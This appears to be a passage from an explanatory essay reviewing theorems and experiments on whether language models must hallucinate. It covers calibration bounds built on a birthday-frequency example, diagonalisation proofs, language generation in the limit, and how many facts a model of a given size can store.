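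Even if different models converged strongly, each could still contradict itself. For example, two networks could both place Paris closer to Lyon than to Tokyo, yet each could give two users different opening years for the same bridge.

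## Must a well-fitted model invent rare facts?

Even if every sentence in the training text were true, the text would leave out most people's birthdays, and a base model that imitates it would still make up birthdays for some of those people. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often this must happen.

### Facts that follow no rule

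Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or what they ate last Tuesday. They find no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get that right without having seen it.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant because the reviews were good. People write such sentences all the time, so a good predictor should give them a realistic probability, and a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a sentence like this that a program makes up, with a name, a place and a day, is almost certainly false.

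Calibration links how a model predicts text to whether it invents facts. Here, the statements a model can generate are grouped by the probability the model gives them, and the model is calibrated if it produces statements from each group as often as people do. This requirement is weak, because a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet it without having learned anything.

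### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, all correct, sampled at random from a source that covers a million people. Of these, 8,000 are of celebrities who come up repeatedly. The other 2,000 are of people mentioned only once, perhaps in an obituary.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much of the source such a sample misses, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one mention at random, the same person will appear in the remaining 9,999 unless that was their only mention, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000 mentions. A sample of this size therefore misses people who account for about 20% of the source's mentions, so the next birthday from the source has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone new. By a standard result that Kalai and colleagues use, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence.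 With 10 million mentions, it would be within 0.2 points.

A model can memorise every birthday in the text, including the 2,000 that appear once. But if it is calibrated, roughly 20% of the birthdays it generates will belong to people outside the text, because that is how often such people come up in the source. It has no basis for choosing their dates, so each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false.

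The number of people mentioned once therefore only indicates how many others are missing from the text. The model doesn't have to get the birthdays of those mentioned once wrong. The estimate divides their number by the total number of mentions, not the number of people. If the 8,000 celebrity mentions cover 1,000 celebrities, two thirds of the people in the text appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

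Kalai and Vempala call the share of facts seen exactly once the monofact rate. For *n* training documents, they prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training text is true, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes regularity, meaning that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

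For sentences about lunch, the third term is negligible because there are so many possible falsehoods. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Subtracting that from 20% gives a negative number, which is useless as a lower bound. The estimate of 19.9% is still sound for the model described above, but proving a useful bound for all calibrated models requires a stronger theorem.

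### From generating to judging

Kalai and colleagues obtained one by comparing the generation of statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The comparison has four steps:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. The source *p* never produces an error. The model *q* produces one with probability err = *q*(E).
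2. Build a test. Half of its statements come from *p* and carry the label "valid". The other half are random picks from E and carry the label "error".
3. Use the model as a judge. It accepts a statement if *q* gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.
4. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that this judge gets wrong, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

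The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It equals |*q*(T) − *p*(T)|, where T is the set of statements the judge accepts, and *q*(T) and *p*(T) are how often the model and the source, respectively, produce statements in T.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When the judge rejects valid statements, twice their share of the test equals the probability that the source produces a rejected statement. The model must produce rejected statements with the same probability, to within δ. Little of that probability can fall on valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and the model gives each rejected one at most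 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

If the text omits the birthdays of 100 people, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. A model with no information gives each statement a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all. It therefore classifies every error correctly but no valid statement correctly, which makes err_iiv one half. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives err ≥ 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.7%, which matches the model's true error rate to one decimal place.

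Some models never produce an error, and the inequality has to allow for them. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, check it against a perfect copy of the source, a model that always answers "I don't know" and a model that picks a valid statement at random. They treat the last one as calibrated by equating the valid statements with the training data. When the source contains facts that the text omits, a model that only repeats its training text is miscalibrated by the missing share. For the 10,000 birthdays, the values are as follows, leaving out |V|/|E|, which is about 0.3%:

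| Model | err | 2·err_iiv | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the source | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Only repeats its training text | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Memorises the text and guesses the rest | 19.9% | 20% | 0% |

A model can therefore avoid errors about arbitrary facts by having all of them or by being miscalibrated.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

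Pretraining tends to reduce miscalibration. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every accepted statement by a factor *s* and rescales the total to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the cross-entropy loss at *s* = 1 has a magnitude of exactly δ, the miscalibration. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so training hasn't finished. For example, if accepted statements have 90% of the probability in the model but 80% in the source, rescaling the model's share to 80% lowers the loss by 0.044 nats per statement. The model that only repeats its training text has infinite loss when a new birthday appears, because it gives new birthdays a probability of zero.

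The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and the loss is measured on fresh text from the source. A model trained many times on the same documents could lower its loss on them by memorising them, and become less calibrated in the process.

Measurements suggest that base models are well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested a related property: whether the probability a model gives to an answer, across all its wordings, matches how often that answer is right. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Post-training or reasoning before answering could break the calibration. Adding parameters to a base model therefore seems unlikely to stop the theorem from applying to it.

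### Birthdays, spelling and letter counting

The reduction also helps explain why models make some kinds of error and not others. A model that learns from correct text can easily tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents. The judge therefore makes few mistakes (err_iiv is small), and the theorem allows an error rate near zero. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so even a skilled judge can't work out the ones missing from the training text.

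Letter counting follows a rule, but some models are badly equipped to apply it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A better model can remove this kind of error without learning any new facts.

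For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a limit that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. With *N* training examples and at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question, min|E_c|, is 364 for birthdays, so the second term is now only about half a percentage point. The central step of the proof is that training cannot depend on an answer the text omits, so we can imagine drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has ended. No model can predict those birthdays better than chance.

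The third term matters when the text is small. At 10,000 examples it is 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for the birthday text, even though the singleton rate is 20%. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 15% at 10 million examples and 19% at a billion. This minimum can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated program whose error rate is just below the singleton rate, apart from sampling error. The program memorises every answer in its text, abstains as often as the source does and otherwise guesses.

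That program also illustrates why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. As with the year the bridge opened, a model that imitates the text well produces "I don't know" only as often as writers do, and someone writing an obituary usually knows the person's birthday.

Invented references are harder to explain in this way. Most publications appear several times, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models hallucinated less about who wrote a paper the more citations it had, across models and disciplines. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found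 that, on one type of question, answers that occurred more often in a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens were more likely to be true. These correlations don't separate facts missing from the training text from facts that the model failed to learn. The singleton bound covers only the missing facts, so a larger model could still improve on the others.

### Experiments with controlled rarity

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts were repeated. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous item. Each fact was a list of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, trained the model on 10,000 statements sampled from the result and had it generate another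 10,000. Any generated list that was not in the full set of true facts counted as a hallucination.

As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50%. This share was only about half the monofact rate, but that doesn't violate the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

They then changed the calibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by giving some training examples extra weight. In a training text of 5,000 statements, counting 312 of them one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The model became overconfident about facts it had seen, so it produced unfamiliar combinations less often.

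Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with seven attributes each. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to less hallucination. In T5-small, at a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition began, while it kept slowly improving in a model trained without the repetition.

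In the GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both ends had little effect. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers could expect. The experiments support the direction of the relationship the theorem predicts better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns report that the numerical relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

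### Must a new statement be false?

The theorems so far assume calibration, so they leave open whether a miscalibrated model could make new statements safely. Das and Srivastava show that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, it couldn't. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. Since the text contains only facts, every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, if the source contains at most *K* facts and |U| possible statements are missing from the text, then with probability at least 1 − *K*/|U|, a model that innovates has a non-zero chance of hallucinating.

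The reasoning holds however the model was trained. If a model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of it falls on falsehoods, because most possible statements are false. A model that concentrates on a few has no basis for choosing the true ones and will probably choose wrongly. For a million people with 365 possible birthdays each, the result implies with 99% confidence that at least 72% of the probability a model gives to new birthday statements falls on false ones.

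Das and Srivastava's bound fills a gap in Kalai and Vempala's older one, which weakens as the training text grows unless two conditions hold. All unseen statements must be equally likely to be true, and people must be expected to write them equally often. Without the second condition, the older bound subtracts a term proportional to the number of training documents. Once that number exceeds about |U|/*K*, the bound no longer rules out eliminating hallucination with enough text. For birthdays, that happens after about 364 mentions. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such term, so a model that innovates at a given rate must hallucinate at a comparable rate however much text it has seen.

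But their result depends on the rate of innovation, which more text might reduce. They also derive a limit by dividing the share of facts missing from the text by *K* + 1, so with a million facts, the guaranteed rate of hallucination is below one in a million.

Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a person and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. This mostly tested whether the output made sense, so it is weak evidence about factual errors in modern models.

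Regularity is the assumption most open to challenge, because real text makes some unseen statements more likely than others. A scientist who predicts the properties of a new material relies on this. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that under strict regularity no model could make more than a negligible number of discoveries. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle, each with a probability of truth between α and β. A model should then make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for every hallucination on the frontier. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery per hallucination.

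Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. In both model families tested, models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct proposals. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also remove some useful guesses.

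### What does scaling change?

Adding parameters doesn't change how often a fact appears in the training text. A small model may fail to memorise many of the birthdays in that text and make more errors than the theorem requires. A larger model can memorise them all and lower its error rate to about 20%, but as long as it remains calibrated, it can't go much lower without more text.

However, a larger model may discover patterns in facts that seemed arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people ate predictable lunches, a model could learn their habits and hallucinate less about them. A first name gives some indication of when a person was born, but hardly any of the exact day. Scaling could therefore reduce the number of facts the theorem applies to, but it will still apply to some.

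More data covers some of the missing people but introduces others who appear only once. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many collections a constant fraction of the entities appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. The error rate can still fall, because the theorem divides the number of entities that appear once by the total number of mentions, and mentions can grow faster than entities. Suppose the 10,000 mentions cover 4,000 people, half of whom appear once. The singleton rate is then 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. A text a hundred times larger might cover 100,000 people, with half of them still appearing once. That is 50,000 single mentions in a million, or 5%.

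In this example, a hundredfold increase in text cuts the rate to a quarter. If the source had a fixed number of facts, enough text would include all of them and the bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore gives a bound for each finite text, but not a minimum that holds at every scale. In practice, though, new people and new papers add facts every day. Developers who want more text often have to add sources such as local records and minor websites, which contain more facts that nobody repeats. They also remove duplicate documents, which can turn a fact stated twice into one stated once.

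How often users see invented facts also depends on what they ask. The theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails. That will happen if people ask about their neighbours' birthdays, but people who ask only about celebrities' birthdays will see fewer invented answers than the theorem predicts.

### How an assistant can escape the bound

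The theorem applies to calibrated base models. Kalai and Vempala say it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's paper gives a simple counterexample, a program that answers what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, an assistant could give the dates in its training text and abstain for everyone else. It would make no errors, and its δ would be 20%.

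An assistant that avoids inventing rare facts would predict human text less well than the base model. Even when the text is entirely true, imitating it as closely as possible and answering as reliably as possible require different behaviour. Post-training can give up some predictive accuracy to make answers more reliable. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala say their theory suggests this pattern, though they note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration from the one measured on such a test.

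However, miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A model that confidently gives everyone the same birthday is badly calibrated and almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests push post-training towards guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. To abstain when it should, an assistant needs some internal signal that distinguishes the birthdays it has learned from those it would have to make up. The theorem doesn't rule out such a signal. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's activations, its probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions.

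## Do the general impossibility proofs settle the question?

The lower bound for rare facts applies only to calibrated models, but some other proofs are meant to cover language models in general, however they are trained. These proofs establish real limits, but mostly for a worst case, and some define hallucination in a way that includes answers a user would call correct or honest. None of them shows how often a real model makes false statements.

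### A truth built from the models' own answers

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes any string as input and eventually stops with an output. The truth is another computable function, *f*, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. As the model trains on more pairs of inputs and correct outputs, it passes through a series of states. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, in every state, it gives a wrong output for at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs. The definition doesn't distinguish a plausible falsehood from "I don't know".

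The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every state of every model in some family as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. If the answers are numbers, a corner of the resulting table might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
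|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | **9** |
| Truth *f* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number in its column, so model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. Training on *f* doesn't prevent these errors. In the order that Xu and colleagues use, a state trained on ten examples is in row 10 or later. If the examples arrive in order, they cover only questions 0 to 9, so they don't include the question that this state gets wrong. In a second theorem, each correct answer differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Model 2 is then wrong about question 2 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

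The argument works for any family of models that a program can list. One such family is the set of all programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this family. For any single computable model, the same argument produces a truth function that the model fails to match.

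But the proof defines the truth function *f* only by making it disagree with every model in the family. Since *f* is computable, some program outside the family gets every answer right. The proof also needs infinitely many questions, because a lookup table can answer any finite list. The birthdays of everyone alive are a finite list, so the theorem can't explain why a chatbot gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for errors on problems that a model can compute.

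The proofs do give some concrete tasks that language models cannot do. One is listing every string of *n* characters over a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 40 there are more than a trillion strings, and no polynomial-time program can list them all as *n* grows. A model that replied that the list is too long to write would fail under the proofs' definition without stating anything false. Another task is ordering items, such as events by date. For any model, some ordering agrees with all the comparisons in its training data but makes its answer about two new items wrong. This resembles Bouyamourn's pair of worlds that share the same text.

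Extra parameters and data can remove errors on truths that a polynomial-time program can compute. But a model with any number of layers is still a polynomial-time program, so it will fail on truths that take exponential time to compute. Xu and colleagues add that a model never hallucinates if it never answers questions outside its training data, but that if it does answer one, some truth function makes that answer wrong.

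### Can the failures be rare enough to ignore?

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program would be a model that never failed on it.

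One reply to these proofs is that an infinite number of failures can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. Questions 20 onwards then make up about one in a million of those asked, so a model could get them all wrong and hardly any user would notice.

Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question. They prove that a suitable training procedure can push this probability below any chosen level, with any chosen confidence short of certainty, under these conditions:

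- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will face.
- Every training answer is acceptable. They say the proof could be extended to require only that the most common answer is, a condition that the texts about the bridge meet only if it opened in 1912.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, developers also need a limit on how often long questions occur.

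The procedure in the proof memorises each training question with its answer. It looks up every new question and returns a blank if it finds no match. Long questions are rare and there are finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the procedure has stored nearly everything people are likely to ask.

The proof can require an enormous number of training examples. Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, and just over 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters, which is too short for "What is the capital of France". To be 99% sure of a hallucination probability below 1%, the formula in the proof requires about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples. Chinchilla trained on about 10¹² tokens. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples any algorithm needs grows exponentially with question length. For any algorithm trained on fewer, there is some combination of correct answers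 and question distribution for which its average hallucination probability is at least one half.

These figures aren't meant as a forecast for real models, because real language has regularities that a model can exploit and the theorem uses none of them. The reply shows that the diagonal argument doesn't explain everyday errors, but it doesn't show that scaling will remove them. In the example of the 10,000 birthdays, the memoriser would fail on the roughly 20% of questions it hasn't seen, and adding parameters wouldn't change that share. The theorem also counts a blank answer as a hallucination unless a blank is acceptable.

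### Producing new valid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game closer to pretraining, because the learner gets only examples of valid text. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a numbered list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so long as each string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string the opponent hasn't revealed. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells it whether its own strings are valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

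In a small example, the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones. One candidate language contains all of them. Each of the others contains every whole number from some starting point upwards, such as −3, −2, −1 and so on. If the opponent reveals 5, 2 and 9, the learner can safely produce 10, because every candidate that contains 9 also contains 10.

The learner succeeds without identifying the language the opponent chose, and no learner can be sure of identifying it. Suppose the opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. A learner that could identify any candidate would eventually have to guess "from 0 upwards". The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. The opponent eventually reveals every whole number, so the true language is the one that contains them all, but the learner never settles on it. Mark Gold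 proved in 1967 that identification is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly when it is possible.

Generation, by contrast, is possible for every numbered list of candidates, even an infinite one. The obvious strategy is to use the first candidate that fits the examples, but this can fail. If the first candidate contains all whole numbers and the true language starts at −3, no valid example will ever contradict the candidate, and the learner may produce numbers such as −50 for ever. The method that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe avoids this:

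1. At step *t*, take the first *t* candidates and discard any that lack a revealed string.
2. Of the rest, keep each candidate that lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The ones kept form a chain, each inside the last.
3. Produce a new string from the narrowest language in the chain.

Any earlier candidate that lacks some string of the true language drops out when the opponent reveals that string. Once all such candidates are gone, the true language is always in the chain. Every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so the narrowest one contains only valid strings, although the learner can never determine that it has reached this point.

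If the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to stop producing invalid strings. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this number depends only on the list, not on the language chosen or the order of the examples. For infinite lists the theorem gives no such number, so the learner may produce many invalid strings first. Still, the result refutes the idea that learning from valid examples must lead to invalid output forever. But it assumes the learner has a list that is certain to include the true language, and no developer has such a list.

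### The cost of breadth

In the game with whole numbers, the safe learner never produces a number below the smallest one it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general method can also end up using an ever narrower part of the true language, and they asked whether this loss was necessary. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that it is necessary for most collections of candidate languages.

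In their version, the training strings are random draws from the true language. They call a model consistent if the chance that it can produce anything invalid falls to zero as the training text grows. Consistency in this sense doesn't require the model's statements to agree with one another. A model has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one. They prove that a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot have both properties.

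For example, suppose the language is a set of whole numbers and the smallest one in the training text is −3. If the learner is willing to produce −4, it will be wrong if the language starts at −3, but if it isn't willing, it will lack breadth if the language contains all whole numbers. More training text may include a smaller number, but the learner then faces the same choice about the next one down.

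Examples labelled as invalid remove the conflict between validity and breadth. The learner can assume that every whole number is valid until it sees a counterexample. If it sees −7 labelled "invalid", it then assumes that the language starts at the smallest valid number it has seen, which will eventually be the true starting point. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with labelled invalid examples, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every numbered list of languages. They suggest that feedback during post-training could have the same effect.

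Both properties are all-or-nothing. A model lacks validity if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing one false sentence, and it lacks breadth if there is even one truth it can't state. An ordinary language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it lacks validity regardless of the theorem unless the program that runs it excludes improbable tokens. A program that only outputs "I am a language model", an example from Kalavasis and colleagues, is valid but can state only one truth. The theorem shows that a trade-off exists, but not how many truths a model must leave out to avoid a given number of falsehoods.

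### Learning from true examples alone

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, instead measure the hallucination rate, the probability that a model's output lies outside the set of facts. They prove that a learner trained only on facts, which must choose from a fixed set of models, may fail to find a good one even when the set has only two models and one of them is good.

In the construction, model 1 produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and model 2 produces numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. In one of two possible worlds, every number in the lower half is a fact, but only a large set of scattered numbers in the upper half are facts. The other world is the mirror image. In both worlds, half the training examples come from each half of the range.

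With 1,000 examples and far more than 2 million scattered facts, the learner will probably never see the same number twice, so the examples look alike in both worlds. But model 1 is always right and model 2 always wrong in the first world, and the reverse is true in the second. For any rule the learner uses, there is a case in which it picks the always-wrong model more than a third of the time. With more examples, repeated numbers would eventually reveal the difference, but adding more scattered facts would make the worlds look alike again.

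The result depends on neither model matching the source of the examples, since a near-perfect fit to error-free text would keep falsehoods rare. A larger set of models may contain a close match, so adding parameters could remove this obstacle. A learner that isn't restricted to a fixed set can also repeat its training examples, which avoids falsehoods entirely but adds nothing new.

To produce new statements safely, the learner needs to know something about what the set of facts can look like. Wu and colleagues assume that the set belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that the class can label true or false in every possible combination. The candidate languages of whole numbers have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them contains −3 but not 5. The learner keeps every candidate set that contains all its training examples, then restricts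 itself to outputs that nearly always fall inside all of those sets. Wu and colleagues prove that it can reach any chosen hallucination rate above zero while being at least as informative as the source. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by that rate.

This is compatible with the theorem on breadth, even for the whole numbers, because Wu and colleagues allow a small error rate and don't require the model to be able to produce every fact. But their method is too slow to use in practice, and it offers little help with arbitrary facts. For example, a million statements that each give a possible birthday for a different person can be true or false in any combination, so the VC dimension is at least a million, and the number of examples the theorem requires grows accordingly.

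Even the right knowledge may not help a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of models. Suppose two lists of 100 statements have one statement in common. Everything on one list is true, but only the shared statement is true on the other. The training text repeats only the shared statement, and each of the two available models picks evenly from one list. The learner has no basis for choosing between them, and 99% of the wrong model's output is false.

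### An auction inside the network

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes the broadest claim. It concerns any question that requires a model to combine differing knowledge from several parts of its network. On such questions, Karpowicz argues, no model can meet four requirements at once:

- Truthfulness: each part does best by reporting what it has learned.
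- Conservation: the parts' contributions of information add up to zero, a condition intended to prevent knowledge from appearing out of nothing.
- Revelation: every part with relevant knowledge contributes it.
- Optimality: the response is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz treats the model's parts as bidders in an auction for influence over the answer. These parts might be attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. The first proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which gives the payments that make honest bidding the best strategy when the bidders' knowledge is independent. In this auction those payments add up to more than zero, but conservation requires them to add up to exactly zero. Karpowicz concedes that independence is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks.

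The second proof drops the independence assumption and treats each part of the network as a forecaster, scored by a rule such as the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. The network averages the forecasts. Conservation now means that the averaged forecast must score no better than the separate forecasts do on average. Suppose two parts assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to the correct word. Their average, 50%, scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, while the separate scores average −0.92. This violates conservation, even though the network has produced no false statement. The violation shows only that the pooled forecast scored better than the separate forecasts did on average, which is a normal reason for pooling forecasts.

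Actual transformers add up the heads' scores before converting them to probabilities, and the third proof covers this case. Karpowicz gives the example of a tiny model with two heads and six tokens, which completes "The quick brown" with "fox" at a probability of 38%. Separately, the heads would give 48% and 15%, an average of 31%. Karpowicz calls the prediction a hallucination, though a lucky one, because its probability is higher than the heads' average. By the usual definition, a correct word isn't a hallucination. Confidence above the average can also be reasonable, as when two independent witnesses agree.

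Karpowicz's measure of excess confidence is 1.9 for this prediction. By the same formula, two heads that each gave the six tokens almost equal probability would score about 1.8, even though the final prediction would also be almost uniform. So the measure mostly reflects the number of tokens and heads, not overconfidence.

All three proofs depend on the conservation requirement, since each derives its contradiction from a sum that isn't zero. An example in the paper suggests that this requirement has little to do with false statements. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. A reply stating only that the model has no information about the outcome fails on revelation, because it leaves out the negotiations. But the reply could also describe the negotiations and add that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz accepts that this fuller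 reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

### The results compared

All the theorems except Karpowicz's assume that the training examples are true or acceptable, so they neither support nor weaken the argument that models inherit contradictions from writers who disagree. The negative results of Xu, Kalavasis, Wu and their colleagues all show that for each learner or family of models, there is some possible truth on which it fails.

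| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Does abstention escape it? | Does scale affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Infinitely many questions; the truth can be any computable function | Every model fails on some truth, infinitely often | Yes, if the model never answers an unseen question | A larger model can handle more truths, but never all |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Acceptable training answers; training questions resemble users' questions | Failures can be as improbable as one likes | A blank counts as a failure unless it is an acceptable answer | More data helps, but the worst case needs exponentially more for longer questions |
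| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | The true language is on a known list; the opponent eventually reveals every string | Output is always valid from some point on | No, the learner must produce a string at every step | More examples eventually suffice |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Valid random examples only; no tolerance for error | Validity and full breadth conflict for most collections | Yes, but the model loses breadth | More valid examples don't help; labelled invalid ones do |
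| Wu and colleagues | True examples only; a fixed set of models | The learner may choose a model that is always wrong | Only if the learner can go outside the fixed set | More examples don't help in the worst case; a larger set of models might |
| Karpowicz | Parts of the network act as separate forecasters; contributions add up to zero | Four formal requirements conflict | No, withholding relevant knowledge counts as a failure | No |

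## How many more facts does a larger model recall?

The number of facts that a model of a given size can recall depends on how much its parameters can store, how often each fact appears in the training text and how obscure the questions are. None of the impossibility proofs gives this number. Experiments show that larger models recall more facts, but that recalling obscure facts takes far more parameters than recalling well-known ones.

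### Storage per parameter

A model has to store arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, one by one. The storage each fact needs depends on the number of possible answers. A person's birthday, if all 365 dates are equally likely, takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and a founding year within the last five centuries takes about 9 bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many such bits a network can hold by training models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date from 67,200 possibilities (16.0 bits), birth city from 200 (7.6), university from 300 (8.2), degree subject from 100 (6.6) and employer from 263 (8.0). With one more bit for the pronoun, each person takes about 48 bits. The city where the person works adds none, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, and a model that has learned where each employer is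 based can work it out.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each person took up about 24 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

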